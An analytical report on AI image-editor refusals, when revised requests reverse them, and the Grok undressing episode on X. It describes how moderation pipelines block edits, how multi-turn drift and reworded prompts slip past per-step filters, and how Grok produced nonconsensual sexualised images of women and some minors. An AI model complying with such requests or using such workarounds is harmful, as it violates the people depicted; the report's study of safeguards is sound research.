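# Whether Revising a Request Can Reverse an AI Model's Refusal, and Why Users Make Requests More Explicit

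## What a refusal is and what reversing it means

Several AI products now let users upload a photograph and edit it by typing what should change, often in a chat where they can ask for further changes. The companies that make these products forbid certain results, including sexual or undressed images of real people made without their consent, and build checks to enforce the rules. A refusal is the system's decision, on policy grounds, not to carry out a request. It may appear as a polite sentence or as an error message in place of the picture.

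After a refusal, the user can send the same request again, explain it, reword it or approach the result in smaller steps. Sometimes the system then provides what it had declined to provide, which is called a reversal. A reversal is welcome if the refusal was a mistake, but it can also mean that a safeguard failed. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the policy allowed, and it also helps to know which part of the system refused.

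### Where an edit can stop

An image editor is usually several programs, though it looks like one to the person using it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for a release of September 2026, describes the sequence. First, a language model checks the request against policy before anything reaches the image model. OpenAI calls a stop at this point an upstream refusal. If the request passes, it goes to the image system, where a second model, the monitor, examines the instruction and the uploaded photograph and blocks the job if either breaks policy. The safeguards also consider the two together. This matters because a harmless picture and a harmless instruction can combine into a harmful result, as Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniSAFE*, a benchmark for systems that handle both text and images. The image model makes the edit only after these checks.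 The monitor then inspects the finished picture, which the user never sees if it breaks policy.

In a chat product, the chat model itself can also refuse a request in its own words. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports the effect of these refusals on image generation in GPT-4o, tested on conversations that hired testers had designed to defeat the safeguards. Adding chat-model refusals to the filters raised the score for avoiding forbidden output from 0.955 to 0.971, but lowered the score for not refusing permitted requests from 0.941 to 0.856.

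The last check is harder to apply to animations. Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), a news report on the next OpenAI release, relays the company's warning that an animation can break policy through its motion or the order of its frames, even if each frame would pass on its own.

Users often cannot tell which stage blocked their request. *Why Was My Generation Blocked Due to Content Moderation?*, from the video and image service Kaiber, states that a single kind of error message may refer to the reference image, the text prompt or the generated result. Black Forest Labs, which sells access to image models, returns "Request Moderated" when a filter flags the input and "Content Moderated" when a filter flags the output. But those labels go to the software developer who calls the service, and the user sees whatever message the developer chose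 to display.

Whether revising can help depends on what triggered the block. If it was the photograph, changing the instruction won't help. If it was the finished picture, the same instruction might pass on another try, because image models draw something different each time. Researchers who test these systems from outside also have to work out what triggered a refusal, so Lee and colleagues split the refusals of the commercial systems they tested into system-level and model-level ones.

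An older audit shows where users see image generators stop a request. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) sent 161 prompts to five generators of the day: three from Stability AI, plus Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, the last through Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. The prompts described people in connection with stigmatized subjects such as illness, childbirth, low income and artistic nudity. The generators censored 24.17% of the 805 attempts. Most often they rejected the prompt before making a picture, and next most often a filter withheld the finished picture. Bing also sometimes showed a black screen, asked for a more specific prompt, returned fewer than the usual four pictures, or blurred them.

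Different products could block the same subject at different stages. Midjourney's text filter rejected a prompt about menstruation, while the other generators accepted the text but blocked the image. All five rejected every prompt that contained a word for nudity, including one for museum visitors looking at a sculpture. This suggested to the researchers that the filters matched keywords and made little use of context.

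The 24.17% figure applies to those prompts, which the researchers chose because they expected trouble, and to generators that newer ones have since replaced. Riccio and colleagues asked for new images, not edits, and did not repeat their prompts to see whether the outcome would change. The list of forms a refusal can take is less dated than the percentage. One of those forms is hard to count because the request is partly fulfilled. The user receives two pictures instead of four and may never notice that a filter removed the others.

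### What a refusal tells the user

When a model does answer in words, the wording varies a good deal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of refusals with three layers. The base layer records whether the model complied fully, in part or not at all. The researchers judged this by what the response delivered, not what it announced, because a model sometimes announces a refusal and then answers anyway, or promises an answer and doesn't give one. The middle layer records the reason. A model may give none (a "bare" refusal), claim that it lacks the ability, point to its provider's rules, or object that the request itself is harmful, improper or illegal. The top layer records whether the model says no outright or leaves the user to infer it, and whether it adds anything, such as an apology, a reproach or an offer of something else.

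Li and colleagues then put 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 language models. They used another model to code the 3,200 responses, after checking its coding against 100 examples that two of the researchers had coded by hand. The models refused in 77% of cases. They gave ethical grounds for 70% of those refusals, no reason for 23%, policy for 6% and inability for 1%. They offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and supplied a safer substitute in 39%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in over 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

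In another 2% of cases, a safety filter stopped the request and the user's side received only an error. Li and colleagues call this "in some ways a maximally bare refusal", since no part of it is in the model's voice, and they exclude these cases from the rest of their analysis. This omission matters little for text models, but such blocks are probably much more common in image editing. When OpenAI tested the more precise of its two Images 2.5 models on prompts meant to produce sexual images, its moderation layers blocked 89.1% of them, compared with 21.9% of prompts across all categories of forbidden content. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary requests are blocked, but they suggest that a filter will often block someone who asks for a picture near the limit on sexual content.

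When a filter returns only an error, the user has to guess what was wrong, and that guess shapes the next request. Even a scolding refusal from the model would at least identify the problem. Li and colleagues suspect that the stated reason for a refusal affects whether people change their behaviour, distrust the model or merely rephrase, but they studied the models' words and did not test how users react.

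None of this fits well when a model silently swaps the request for a tamer one. In image editing, the resulting picture falls short of the instruction, and the reason might be caution or poor drawing. Lee and colleagues note that a low rate of harmful pictures is ambiguous in the same way, because a model that can't follow instructions will also produce few harmful pictures.

### What carries over from one turn to the next

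A turn is one user request and the system's response to it. Products differ in what the next turn starts from. OpenAI offers developers one option that returns an image from a single prompt and another that continues a conversation. In the second, the developer passes along the identifier of an earlier response or image, and the model can continue from it. The model chooses whether to edit the image already in the conversation or generate a new one, unless the developer specifies which.

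Lee and colleagues write the second arrangement as a chain. Text instructions are $T$ and images are $I$:

$$T_1 \to I_1, \quad I_1 + T_2 \to I_2, \quad \dots, \quad I_3 + T_4 \to I_4$$

Each output becomes part of the next input, so changes accumulate. The fourth instruction may look innocent and ask for very little, yet produce a picture, $I_4$, that the system would have refused if the user had asked for it at the start. According to Lee and colleagues, filters that look at one step at a time often miss this.

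The text of a conversation also carries over, which can help or hurt a revised request. A purpose the user stated two turns ago can still explain the current request, but the refused request also remains in the conversation. In the conversational version, however, OpenAI's chat model automatically rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. In the company's own example, a short request for a cat hugging an otter gains remarks about mood and style. The later stages may therefore work from words the user never wrote, and the rewriting may drop an explanation the user included.

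An account's history lasts longer than any conversation. OpenAI describes suspending accounts over patterns of misuse, though it says this explicitly only for biological risks. It also recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a scrambled identifier for each end user to image requests, and it suggests that they use its moderation results to intervene with accounts that keep submitting flagged content. Riccio and colleagues found Midjourney hard to audit because repeated flagged prompts put them at risk of a ban.

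A new conversation doesn't include the earlier requests, the refusal or the record of how any existing picture was made. The user's account carries over if the product tracks accounts. An honest user has to explain everything again, and a filter that would have detected a drift across several turns can check only one request.

### Four responses, and two senses of "explicit"

An illustrator preparing a leaflet on breast self-examination might upload a plain outline of a torso, ask the image editor to turn it into a diagram, and be refused. In the 2024 audit, eight of the ten prompts on reproduction and women's health triggered some form of moderation.

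She might repeat the same request, in which case any difference in the answer must come from the system. She might reword it, asking for the same diagram in other terms without adding information. Or she might clarify it by explaining that the diagram is for a patient leaflet and needs labels, a simple line style and arrows that show how the hand should move. Rewording and clarification are both revisions, and in practice one message often combines them.

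Escalation differs in that it is a series of revisions, each asking for a result closer to a policy limit or past it. The illustrator does not escalate, however many messages she sends. A user who asks for a picture of a real person to become more sexual at every turn is escalating, even if the model never refuses.

Her clarified request is more explicit than her first one only in the sense that it is more specific. It isn't more sexually explicit, since the picture she wants shows exactly what it would have shown before. The two senses are easy to confuse when the subject is nudity, which can lead people to misread the evidence. If the requests in a log grow longer and more detailed after refusals, that doesn't necessarily mean they grow more sexual. Providers even ask for the extra detail. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* advises blocked customers to be more specific,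 saying that vague prompts are more likely to trigger moderation. A request can also become much more sexual without getting any longer.

The system cannot verify her claim about the leaflet. Anyone can claim a medical purpose, and the claim reads the same whether or not it is true. Her other additions are more reliable because, unlike a stated purpose, they constrain the picture itself. A filter can check the output for labels, arrows and a line style, and a labelled line drawing would be of little sexual use to someone who had lied about the leaflet.

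### When a later yes counts as a reversal

A reversal occurs when a system refuses a request and later complies with another request for substantially the same result. If the illustrator gets her diagram, the system has reversed its refusal. It hasn't if she instead accepts a drawing of a fully clothed woman reading a leaflet, although someone counting carelessly would record a refusal followed by a success.

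The definition is meant to cover both good and bad reversals. If the policy permits the result, the second answer corrects an over-refusal, but if the policy forbids it, the first answer was right and the second is a failed safeguard. The sequence of events in a log can look identical in both cases. Reversals are harder to classify when the policy permits a picture for one purpose and forbids it for another. We can then judge only whether the system acted reasonably on what the user told it.

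A reversal also doesn't prove that the revision caused it. The cause may have been chance or a change in the filters between the two requests. OpenAI's card for the previous version, Images 2.0, describes the same blocks on input and output as the card for 2.5, but the company says it keeps retraining the monitor behind them. To show that the new wording caused the reversal, a tester would have to resend the old wording to the same version of the system and see how often it works.

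The reversal rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose a system refuses 100 requests, 40 of the users try again, and 10 of them succeed. The reversal rate is 10% of all refusals, or 25% of the refusals that users contested. Both differ from the harmful-output rate (often called the attack success rate in papers), which is the share of all test requests that yield an output judged to break policy. A benchmark that sends each request only once can measure the harmful-output rate but not the reversal rate, because it includes no second attempts.

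## Records of image-editing requests and how they grow more explicit

Most people edit pictures in private, so outsiders rarely learn what they ask for or what they try after a refusal. At the end of December 2025, however, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from X's owner xAI, to undress people in photographs that other users had posted. The requests and edited pictures were public, and within days journalists and researchers had collected thousands of examples.

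Image-editing requests to Grok seem to have grown more sexual overall, starting with changes of clothes. News accounts tend to describe users escalating their own requests in this way, but the requests came from thousands of people and could have become more sexual as a whole without any one user escalating. Grok also often complied the first time, so many users who went on to ask for more had no refusal to reverse.

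### How the edits spread

X users can tag Grok in a reply to any post, and Grok answers in the same thread. Some users did this to ask Grok to undress people in photos. According to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos* (2026), an investigative report exposed the practice in May 2025, and Grok then began declining such requests. At the end of the year, X added an image-editing tool, which the German broadcaster DW describes as an "edit image" button, and many complaints followed.

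So Grok had refused one kind of request and some months later granted it. A change in the product is a likelier cause than cleverer wording, because AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, states that simple, direct requests were enough. Still, a user who was refused in the summer and succeeded in December with a reworded request might well have credited the new wording.

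The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for the start of the new round, and the earliest recent request it found that Grok had fulfilled was from 17 December. Requests increased on 27 December, and Grok had received hundreds by the 30th. The volume then rose sharply. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them, or 41%, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate a share of 65%, counting men and children as well. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. That is about 160,000 a day, which is quite close to the 200,000 a day implied by the New York Times's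 estimate, given that the two used different definitions.

None of these totals shows how many people were involved or how often each of them tried. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an AI Forensics report, comes closer. It covers 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, which Bouchaud collected without filtering for content. About 8,500 users had requested them, an average of 2.4 images each. These users may have kept revising one picture or moved from one photograph to the next. The Quint describes a user who moved between photographs, making similar requests under posts by several different people on 27 December.

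Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, again without a content filter. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies someone else had written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image, but the figures cover every use of Grok, including ordinary questions, so they don't measure abuse. They do show that it was normal on X to call on Grok under someone else's post.

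This arrangement made imitation easy. In *Grok Supercharges the Nonconsensual Pornography Epidemic*, Williams (2026) describes how the altered picture appeared in the thread moments after the request, and how some users made a running joke of posting the request under photographs from news outlets and other official accounts. Anyone who arrived later could see the original photograph, the successful request and the result together, then copy the request, apply it to another person or ask for something more explicit. The Quint also found users on Reddit and Discord sharing requests that had produced sexual images and, when Grok began blocking some of them, discussing how to reword them.

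### What users asked Grok to change

The Quint gives a rough order in which types of request became common. At first, users asked Grok to replace ordinary clothes with swimwear or other minimal clothing. The trend took off when they realised that Grok would also make a garment smaller or see-through. They then began specifying garments and camera angles, and some requested detailed sexual imagery. By the second half of January, users were also asking for changes to a woman's size, hair, race and general appearance.

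Only some of these changes make a picture more sexual. A smaller garment does, but a different hairstyle usually just adds detail, and a different camera angle may do either.

Nana Nwachukwu, a researcher in AI governance at Trinity College Dublin, collected requests while the trend was under way. She told The Quint that a model might treat a change into swimwear like any other change of clothes, such as into a green shirt. Requests to enlarge parts of a woman's body or put her in a sexual pose stood out in her sample because they were clearly not routine edits, yet Grok carried them out. If she is right, users did not have to disguise sexual requests as innocent ones, and the more explicit requests in her sample are not by themselves evidence that anyone was gradually working around a safeguard.

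Nwachukwu (2026) states in *TfGBV Grok NCII Dataset* that her data contain only publicly visible posts, and only fragments of their text, and may not represent the full scope of what happened. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* mentions a researcher, probably Nwachukwu, who had catalogued almost 500 cases. These records are enough to establish which kinds of request occurred and that Grok fulfilled them, but they are a weak basis for estimating how common each kind was among millions of images.

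Press reports show how requests changed across all users, not how any one person's requests changed. If 100 people ask for swimwear on Monday and 100 other people ask for something more revealing on Thursday, requests have escalated overall even though no individual has asked for anything more explicit than before. The Thursday users may have seen Monday's pictures and started from there. Reporters who had already written about swimwear may also have paid more attention to whatever was worse.

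### One hour on 7 January

*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, analyses a larger sample of 1,625 requests that users sent to Grok on X between 10:59 and 11:59 on 7 January 2026. Of these, 1,168 (72%) concerned images of women and 457 concerned images of men. CIR classed 98% of the requests about women as sexualised, meaning they sought simulated nudity, sexual poses or exaggerated body parts. It classed 66% of those about men the same way, but requests about men were more often meant to humiliate, through ridicule, feminine clothing or ethnic caricature.

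CIR's 98% comes from a search for abusive requests, so a high share was to be expected. Because X restricts what outsiders may download, CIR could not collect everything and searched by keyword and theme instead. It describes the result as a set of requests for abusive imagery and acknowledges the selection bias. In Bouchaud's unfiltered collection from a week earlier, 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing. That figure is a share of finished images, while CIR's is a share of requests, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the keywords. Still, 53% is the better guide to what Grok was producing at the time.

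CIR also found that over half of the requests contained similar or repeated language, which may be more useful here. Dozens were near-identical, as if users had copied and pasted them. Keyword selection probably inflates that share as well, since requests that share a keyword tend to resemble one another, but it doesn't explain why whole sentences match.

Copying doesn't fit well with the idea that users escalate gradually. Someone who pastes a request that has already worked for another person may never send a milder one. One account could also have pasted the same request under many photographs. CIR reports that prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse, and it examined the twenty busiest. Only six of them had joined in 2025, although CIR had suspected that people were opening new accounts to avoid blame. CIR does not report whether the busy accounts sent stronger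 requests about the same photograph or a single request for each of many targets.

In the requests about women, CIR saw little variation "beyond intensifying exposure", which is the closest its data come to showing escalation. But CIR compared different requests made within the same hour, so its finding describes a range from less to more revealing. To show a sequence, CIR would have had to group the requests by account and photograph and put them in time order. An hour is also too short to capture a user who asked for swimwear at ten o'clock and something more revealing at noon.

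### Decoy editors on Hugging Face

People who made the requests on X knew that others were watching and had seen what others had asked for. AI Forensics later observed people who had no such audience. It did this on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where anyone can run small demonstration programs called "Spaces" in a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes how the organisation ran its own image-editing Spaces for a week and recorded the instructions that visitors typed. These Spaces were decoys that produced no pictures and showed every visitor a generic error message.

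The decoys collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model, which can read both pictures and text, sorted them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The model classified 73% of the submissions as sexual. The rest were everyday jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph. Of the sexual submissions, 83% (about 60% of all submissions) were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. In 6.7% of the sexual submissions, the target was a minor. A recognisable public person appeared in 3.6% of all submissions, but Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the remaining faces were real and how many were AI-generated.

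The decoys did not advertise sexual use, so Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound on the share of sexual requests that such editors handle. The error message gives some reason to doubt this. Someone who wanted a background removed could try another of the platform's many editors, while someone who suspected that a filter had blocked a sexual request might reword and resend it. Each new wording would probably count as a separate submission, so a few persistent people could have pushed the percentage up.

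This is impossible to check because the researchers, sensibly protecting visitors' privacy, recorded no accounts, internet addresses or device identifiers. Ten submissions could have come from ten people or from one. The researchers also removed duplicates, which would have been the simplest sign that somebody had tried again.

Even so, the decoys rule out one form of gradual escalation. They never returned a picture, so no visitor could have received a mild edit there, liked it and asked for a stronger one. Yet most requests to these ordinary-looking editors were sexual, and some of those were long and detailed. Visitors may have worked up to them on another site.

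On Hugging Face, users would seldom have needed to work up to an explicit request. Bouchaud and Semenzin plainly asked nine models that power leading image-editing Spaces to show partial nudity in an AI-generated picture of a person, and seven complied. They also had a language model review the code of popular Spaces across 14 kinds of task. Only 3% of the reviewed Spaces that produced images or video checked the finished result, and none checked the instruction or the uploaded picture. People who expect an editor to do whatever they type have little reason to start with a harmless request.

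The study can't show how people respond to refusals, because visitors saw the same error message whether they asked for nudity or a cleaner background, and the message gave no policy reason. A real filter would have allowed the background request. Some visitors may have thought a safety filter had blocked them, while others may have thought the program was broken.

### One user who asks for more, or many

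The records that show one person's requests in order come from journalism. Journalists reviewed public requests sent to Grok during ten minutes on 2 January for Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), and counted 102 attempts to put people in swimwear, most of them aimed at young women. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly complied in seven more, sometimes by going as far as underwear but no further. The remaining 74 were not necessarily refusals, because most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes and Grok doesn't appear to have answered some at all.

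Reuters describes two users who made follow-up requests. The first asked Grok to put a woman in revealing swimwear, and Grok did. The user then asked for the garment to be smaller and more transparent, and Grok did not appear to respond. This user made a more sexual request after Grok had complied with the first, so there was no earlier refusal to reverse.

The second user asked Grok to take off a woman's outfit. Grok dressed her in everyday casual clothes, and the user then asked for revealing swimwear. Reuters could not establish whether Grok complied. Reuters wrote that the user had become "more explicit". The new request was certainly more specific, but less clearly more sexual, since the first request, taken literally, was to undress the woman and the second was to put her in a garment. The user may have been stating the original wish more clearly. It is also unclear whether Grok had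 refused the first request. The casual clothes could have been a cautious substitute, or Grok may have interpreted the instruction as a request for a change of outfit.

When requests come from a crowd, each person may ask only once. A musician in Rio de Janeiro told Reuters that strangers had used Grok to undress her in a New Year's Eve photograph. When she protested on X, a flood of copycats asked for even more explicit pictures of her. Her protest helped prompt these requests, an effect that no model of a single user and an image editor would predict. In another example, from Bouchaud, a teenager posted a picture of herself with an innocent request, and other users added requests to ridicule or sexualise her. Grok complied with all the requests that the report lists. But the list has no times or account names, so it doesn't show which request came first or whether one user was trying to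 outdo another.

Crowd escalation broadens the usual idea of a revision, because on X a user could build on the system's response to somebody else. A rule that suspends an account after several increasingly sexual requests might stop the first user in the Reuters report, but it wouldn't stop ten accounts that each send one request under the same photograph. To catch those, the system would have to track requests by the person pictured, or at least by thread.

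For the question of reversals, it matters whether users escalate after Grok complies or after it refuses. If Grok grants a request and the user asks for more, researchers may learn from the record where its limit lies, but not whether that limit gives way when someone pushes. Most of the evidence from X around New Year shows users escalating after Grok complied. Signs of escalation after refusal appear mainly once Grok had become more restrictive. Williams observed on 13 January that it seemed to be refusing some requests while still fulfilling others. On 9 January, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that users were using to produce forbidden images. Some people therefore did get past the blocks, but no one can calculate a reversal rate because the number who tried and failed is unknown.

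### What a linked record would need

Measuring escalation properly would require a record of each person's requests in order, the picture they concern and the system's answer to each one. Each existing collection has some of this. Nwachukwu replaced usernames with codes, using a standard method that normally gives the same name the same code. It might therefore be possible to group posts by account, but the partial text would make it hard to tell a revision from a new request. Bouchaud counted the users behind the 20,000 images, but a collection of finished images leaves out requests that Grok declined, so any reconstruction of a user's series would lack the refusals.

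Studies of older forums, where people post a photograph and ask others to make a sexual image from it, don't show how people revise their requests. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), which examines such threads on the message board 4chan, used a language model to decide whether each message was a request. It counts very short appeals, pictures posted with almost no text, and requests to repeat an earlier edit with a different person. These labels can show how many requests people make, but not whether a message revises an earlier one, and requests with almost no text have little wording to revise.

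*It Takes a Forum* (2026) does follow individuals, though for another purpose. Forum members fulfilled 983 of the 26,523 requests it found, or 3.7%. For requests to generate an image, the figure was 62 of 17,702. The forums differ from Grok in that an unsuccessful request usually gets no reply, rather than a refusal, and the user has no AI model to retry it with. More than 95% of the posts were anonymous, so the researchers could study changes in behaviour only among 391 named users, who had written 12,069 posts. Some of these users went from asking for images to making them, which the researchers associate with contact with members who taught others how. It seems that a person whose requests fail can switch tools instead of changing the request, in which case a log from a single image editor would show only that the person stopped using it.

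No known study follows linked sequences of requests to Grok, but the data for one exist. AI Forensics analysed about two thousand user conversations with Grok, and a conversation would ordinarily keep one person's requests and the system's answers in order. Its policy brief reports what the content depicted, which was overwhelmingly nudity or sexual activity, but not what the users had asked for first.

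## Why people revise their requests

The records from X show what people asked Grok to do, but not why they changed their requests. Some reasons have nothing to do with policy. People who use image generators revise constantly, mostly after the system has produced a picture rather than refused, and these revisions tend to make their requests longer and more specific. Researchers therefore need to compare how requests grow after a refusal with how they grow without one.

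### Revision without a refusal

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, studied prompts that people had sent to three image-generation systems. The logs for two of them, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, recorded who sent each prompt and when. For these two, they counted a user's prompts as one session until the user paused for more than 30 minutes. The median session contained four prompts on Midjourney and five on Stable Diffusion, compared with one query in a web search session. The means were about 10 and 14 because some sessions ran very long. Between one prompt and the next, the median user added, deleted or replaced three words on Midjourney and five on Stable Diffusion.

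Some of these changes narrowed the request, for instance by replacing a word with a more precise one. Others tried an alternative, such as a woman instead of a man, a cat instead of a dog, or blue instead of red. Xie and colleagues call this exploratory prompting. A user doing this may have no particular picture in mind, in which case later prompts don't clarify the first one.

In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) divided Midjourney prompts from early 2023 into "threads", each meant to capture work on a single picture. Two consecutive prompts belonged to the same thread if one contained the other or if they had enough words in common. This produced 107,051 threads with an average of only 1.58 prompts each. Threads are shorter than the sessions in the other logs probably in part because of how they are defined, since half an hour of prompting can cover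 several pictures. But the word-overlap rule can also split work on one picture, because a completely reworded request looks like the start of a new thread. Anyone counting reversals in a log would also have to decide how to group requests, since a reversal requires two requests for substantially the same result.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the 645 threads with ten or more prompts. On average, the prompts grew longer, their sentences became more complex, and they became more predictable to a language model. They also contained more repeated words and more "magic words," the researchers' term for stock phrases such as "8K" that users believe will improve a picture but that add little to its description.

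The researchers offer two explanations and find some support for both. Users may write longer and more complex prompts because they look at the picture and notice that they left something out. They may also use magic words and repetition because they are learning which kind of language Midjourney responds to. They don't estimate how much each explanation contributes, and the two are hard to separate because longer texts tend to be more predictable anyway.

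As users revised their requests, long first prompts tended to get shorter and short ones longer. Some of this would happen by chance, since an unusually long prompt is likely to be followed by a shorter one, but it also fits the idea that users find a length that works.

I would not put much weight on the size of these effects.

The 645 threads are 0.6% of the total and come from the most persistent users. Midjourney users could request larger versions of pictures they liked, and the prompts for those pictures averaged 16.67 words, compared with 14.78 for the rest. A classifier given only the text of a prompt identified its group correctly 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed all prompts that contained images, so their results apply to new pictures, not edits of photographs.

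### The same goal with different models

Researchers cannot tell from logs whether users changed what they wanted or only how they asked for it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, removed that doubt by giving participants an image to copy. In December 2023, they showed each participant one of 15 target images and asked for at least ten prompts within 25 minutes, with a bonus for the closest copies. The image model had no access to earlier attempts. The analysis covers 1,893 participants.

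The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which the language model GPT-4 first rewrote the prompt. Participants did not know which version they had. The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten pictures from it and averaging their similarity to the target, so that one unusually close match wouldn't inflate the score.

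DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts 24% longer than DALL-E 2 users did, and the gap widened over the ten attempts. They were also more likely to build on their previous prompt. The extra words seem to have been descriptive, since nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the text in both groups.

Jahani and colleagues then ran the prompts written for one model through the other. Write $Q(m, p)$ for the average similarity to the target when model $m$ receives prompts written for model $p$. The gain from the newer model splits into two parts:

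$$Q(3,3) - Q(2,2) = \underbrace{[Q(3,2) - Q(2,2)]}_{\text{better model, same words}} + \underbrace{[Q(3,3) - Q(3,2)]}_{\text{same model, adapted words}}$$

The total gain was modest, at 0.0164, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The better model accounted for 0.0084 and the adapted wording for 0.0079 (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding). Prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2. So people wrote in more detail when the model could use it, though nobody had told them which model they were using. The 2026 journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, which adds a second task and brings the total to 3,750 participants, emphasizes that the importance of adapting depends on the task. The roughly even split between model and wording applies where the goal is fixed and unambiguous.

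It doesn't follow that prompts will keep getting longer as models improve. Jahani and colleagues describe a user of skill $s$ who decides how much effort $x$ to put into prompting a model of quality $\theta$, at a cost of $k$ per unit of effort. The user maximises $1 - e^{-\theta s x} - kx$, which gives

$$x^* = \frac{\ln(\theta s / k)}{\theta s}$$

The researchers state that this effort rises with the quality of the model, but under the formula that is true only while $\theta s$ is less than about 2.72 times $k$. Beyond that point, effort falls as the model improves. The 24% therefore describes how people used DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in 2023, and they may need fewer words with current models.

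GPT-4's hidden rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the advantage that participants otherwise gained from using DALL-E 3 instead of DALL-E 2 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

This hidden rewriting could frustrate users. Suppose a user asks for a plain office building and the rewriter adds a sunset. The user, who can't see the added words, asks for a grey sky, and the rewriter turns that into storm clouds. The rewriting in this experiment favoured attractive, detailed pictures over faithful copies, so it might help a user who has only a vague idea of what to make. But a user with a definite picture in mind may send increasingly specific requests because the results keep failing to match it. If the subject were the human body, someone reading the log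 could mistake those requests for sexual escalation.

### What people do after a refusal

Jahani and colleagues treated prompts that set off a safety filter as a technical problem and discarded them. The best evidence on refusals comes from text chat. *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) estimates whether a refusal makes people stop.

Models refuse risky requests more often, and people who send risky requests may be less likely to continue anyway, so directly comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer would be misleading. With one model, Koala-13b, the raw difference between the groups was 21 percentage points. After Kireyev adjusted for what people had asked, the difference was 3 points.

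The method relies on language models generating text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. One request appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and answered once. If chance decided which user got the answer, any difference in what the users did next should be due to the refusal. This is called a natural experiment because the refusals were close to random without anyone having randomized them.

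Kireyev started with 354,127 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept those whose opening message a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. A language model then labelled each first response as a refusal or not. The outcome was whether the user sent another message in the same conversation. Kireyev compared refusals and answers to near-identical opening messages, and also used a statistical model of the whole sample that estimates, from the content of each message, how likely a refusal was and how likely the user was to continue. The quantity of interest is

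$$\tau = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,]$$

where $T = 1$ means that the model refused, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ record whether the user would continue after a refusal and after an answer. Each conversation reveals only one of the two, so similar conversations have to supply the other.

Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would continue by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The effect also depends on the user population. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the chance by 7.6 points in one sample of WildChat traffic and by 2.9 in another.

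For GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, refusals appeared to raise the chance of another message by 8.2 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from −5.9 to +22.2, so there may well be no effect. Kireyev traced the apparent increase to persistent users who kept retrying requests the model had refused. Comparing only conversations from different users reduced the estimate to 1.9 points.

The causal claim depends on several assumptions. One is that nothing except the measured content and risk of a message influences both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. Kireyev calculates that in six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would have to at least triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. Another assumption is that the model has a real chance of either refusing or answering each message. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests, often so predictably that Kireyev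 could not obtain a precise estimate. The claim also assumes that one conversation does not affect another.

That last assumption is the most worrying. Many of the matched conversations came from the same user, so some people evidently repeated a request in separate conversations. Someone who leaves after a refusal and immediately tries again in a new conversation counts as having left, even though they haven't given up. Comparing different users doesn't solve this, because the user who was refused could still have retried in another conversation. The 3 to 17 points are best read as the effect on staying in the conversation, which may be larger than the effect on giving up.

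The logs run from April 2023 to July 2025 and contain only English text conversations, many of them from enthusiasts and people testing the models. None of the models is current, and users may react differently to an image editor that returns an error message. The form of a refusal may also matter. With one version of GPT-4 Turbo, the penalty was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones, though the confidence intervals overlap and a longer refusal doesn't necessarily give a better reason.

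Kireyev also used a language model to sort what users wrote when they did continue:

| The user's next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retried or rephrased the request (after an answer: repeated or refined it) | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tried to manipulate or threaten the model | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changed the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complained | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Offered thanks or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
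| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

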